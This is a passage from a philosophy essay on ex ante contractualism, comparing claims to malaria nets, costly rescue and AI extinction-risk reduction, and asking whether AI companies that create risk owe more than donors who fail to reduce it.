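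The essay concedes that preventing extinction from AI takes priority over providing nets if extinction is likely enough within the lifetimes of people now alive and we can lower the risk by enough. It also concedes that lowering a person's risk of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% might matter more than lowering someone else's risk of death from 20% to 10%. Under proportional discounting, this would be true only if the torture were more than a thousand times as bad as death. To keep very unlikely horrors from dominating, the essay suggests that contractualists may dismiss some probabilities as too low to matter, which brings back the cutoff view.

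### A net is a small chance too

Readers commenting on *If Contractualism, Then AMF* pointed out that a net doesn't do much for any one child either. One of them, Michael, used figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which show that malaria typically kills fewer than 0.3% of people a year where AMF works. A net lasts about two years, so it lowers the average user's risk of death by at most about 0.6 percentage points. That is 60 times the cut from our research programme, but a patient who will certainly die has a claim more than 160 times as strong as the child's.

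Another commenter imagined Mary, who will die unless somebody spends $1 billion on a cure. A $3 donation from every American would be enough. But $3 is also roughly the price of a mosquito net, and $1 billion worth of nets might save tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives. A contractualist who goes by each person's prospects apparently has to cure Mary instead of buying the nets.

The next table assumes that nets lower the risk to each of 10,000 children by 0.6 percentage points. The last column gives the defensible version of the full-weight view, which multiplies *H* by the chance that the spending saves at least one person.

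| Use of the money | Expected deaths prevented | Strongest claim, proportional discounting | Strongest claim, full-weight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat one patient | 1 | *H* | *H* |
| Nets for 10,000 children | 60 | 0.006 *H* | almost *H* |
| Cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | *H*/10,000 | *H*/10,000 |

Proportional discounting without aggregation ranks the three options in the reverse order of expected deaths. The full-weight view supports nets much better because it treats the patient and the child whom a net will save as having nearly equal claims, so the number of children then determines the choice. Curran's 2022 paper has a similar case, in which five doses of a medicine can either cure Bernard or protect five people, exactly one of whom would otherwise fall fatally ill. Bernard has the stronger claim ex ante, but the claims are equal ex post. The conclusion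 about AMF therefore fits the full-weight view better than the ex ante contractualism that the essay assumes.

Fischer replied that people have weaker claims to very expensive help, which counts against Mary. Fischer added that donors usually choose among a few serious options, and that nets can be a better choice than extinction prevention even if something else would be better than both. Fischer considers the neglect of unidentified victims bad but not fatal, because every moral theory has terrible problems. Fischer would keep ex ante contractualism as one of several theories to consult.

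Fischer also welcomed Michael's suggestion that risks of death, however small, may always add up against other deaths. This would put the nets ahead of the patient. But 8 billion claims of *H*/10,000 could then add up too, so the argument against preventing extinction would fail.

### One grant or sixty

Michael's other objection was that the answer depends on how much money we consider at once. More money for nets protects more children, but each child's risk of death still falls by at most 0.6 percentage points. More money for preventing extinction keeps lowering the same people's risk. Suppose each grant against extinction lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000. One grant gives each person a far weaker claim than a child has to a net, but 60 grants together give each person an equal claim, and 61 give a stronger one. Yet if 61 donors each consider only their own grant, they will all buy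 nets.

Fischer agreed that these are the right numbers to argue about, but doubted that anyone can reduce the risk from AI by much. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, their precautions would lower each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, less than a tenth of the reduction from a net. On the estimate they consider more realistic, the precautions would achieve nearly half as much as a net. Michael added that a net might lower the risk for some people with weak immune systems by 15 percentage points, and few people think any programme could reduce the risk of extinction by that much.

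Contractualists have their own reason to assess the whole programme, since Scanlon's theory assesses principles, not single acts. Assessing the whole programme makes the case for nets depend on real evidence about what large programmes achieve. But it doesn't help that case against the claims of patients who would otherwise certainly die. Even a programme that lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, saving 400 million people on average, would give each person a claim of only *H*/20.

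The order of decisions can also matter. Suppose a charity is certain to help *A* and is deciding whether to investigate *B* and *C*, after which each of the three would have a one-in-three chance of help. *A*'s chance would fall by 67 percentage points and the others' would rise by only 33 each, so the charity may not investigate. But if it considers *B* first, *A*'s chance falls by 50 points and *B*'s rises by 50, which is permissible. Adding *C* then lowers *A*'s and *B*'s chances by 17 points each and raises *C*'s by 33, so the charity must add *C*.

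### Dangers that everyone shares

A commenter named Eli asked how a society of contractualists could deal with climate change or prevent a war between great powers, when each person's contribution makes so little difference to anyone. Fischer replied that we probably don't owe it to anybody to work on climate change while children are starving or dying of preventable diseases. Eli found this bizarre, because if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would work on climate change.

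As one commenter noted, the Against Malaria Foundation can use only so much money. Once everyone who needs a net has one, the money can go elsewhere. But there will always be patients whom an expensive enough treatment could save, so a society that compares claims one by one might never address the dangers its members share.

Eli also raised an example from Parfit, in which a camper leaves broken glass in the woods and a child steps on it 20 years later. The chance that any particular person would be the victim was tiny. Fischer answered that contractualists can call the camper callous, and that in any realistic case nobody has a weighty interest in leaving the glass there. Proportional discounting gives the same result, since even a tiny complaint is decisive when nothing opposes it. But governments can't use this reasoning for climate change, because their money always has other uses.

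### Does it matter who created the danger?

The camper created a danger, whereas Arthur could only reduce an existing one. Most people think this difference matters, and Rethink Priorities' essay says in passing that causing small harms seems harder to justify than failing to prevent them. The formula *C* = *p* × *H* ignores this difference, because a company whose new model adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's risk and a donor who declines to remove a risk of that size leave people worse off by the same amount.

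Much of the difference comes from the competing complaints. The donor may be choosing between preventing extinction and helping dying patients, whose claims are much stronger than a complaint of *H*/10,000. The company may be offering only a model that saves each user chores equivalent to six hours of life. The same small complaint is decisive against that benefit, because a 1 in 10,000 risk of death takes about 35 hours of expected life from someone with 40 years left.

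We could also give extra weight to complaints against people who create a danger. If we multiplied these complaints by ten, everyone would have a complaint of *H*/1,000 against the company. That is still much weaker than a dying patient's claim, so the company could apparently release the model and give its safety budget to a hospital. A case in the essay seems to support this. Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window, and he can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from an agonizing death. Bill should save Carl, even though he owes Ann a window. But Bill has already broken the window, while the company can still avoid the conflict by not releasing the model. Having a good use for the safety budget doesn't entitle the company to create the danger.

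On the cutoff view, the result depends on what we compare with the threshold. If we ignore changes of 1 in 10,000 or less, nobody can object to the donor or to the company. If we apply the threshold to the total risk and trim the tails, a fall from 10% to 9.99% and a rise from 10% to 10.01% both count in full. Either way, the view treats the donor and the company alike unless we give them different thresholds. Regulators do something like that, since HSE's limits apply to whoever runs a dangerous site, not to passers-by who could have made it safer.

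The distinction between adding a shared risk and failing to reduce it matters most to the full-weight view in its extreme form, where *C* = *H* whatever the odds. Without it, everyone you could have protected slightly from anything would have a full complaint against you, and no one could answer all those complaints. Multiplying by the chance that somebody dies removes this problem, but it also removes the distinction.

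AI companies often both create the risk and pay for research to reduce it. A company deciding whether to fund another safety experiment may find that the experiment would lower each person's risk by only 1 in 10,000, and that bed nets would do more for each child. That comparison would be appropriate for a philanthropist, but the company's critics can object to the whole risk it is adding. The company can answer them only by reducing that risk, stopping, or showing that the people exposed get enough in return.
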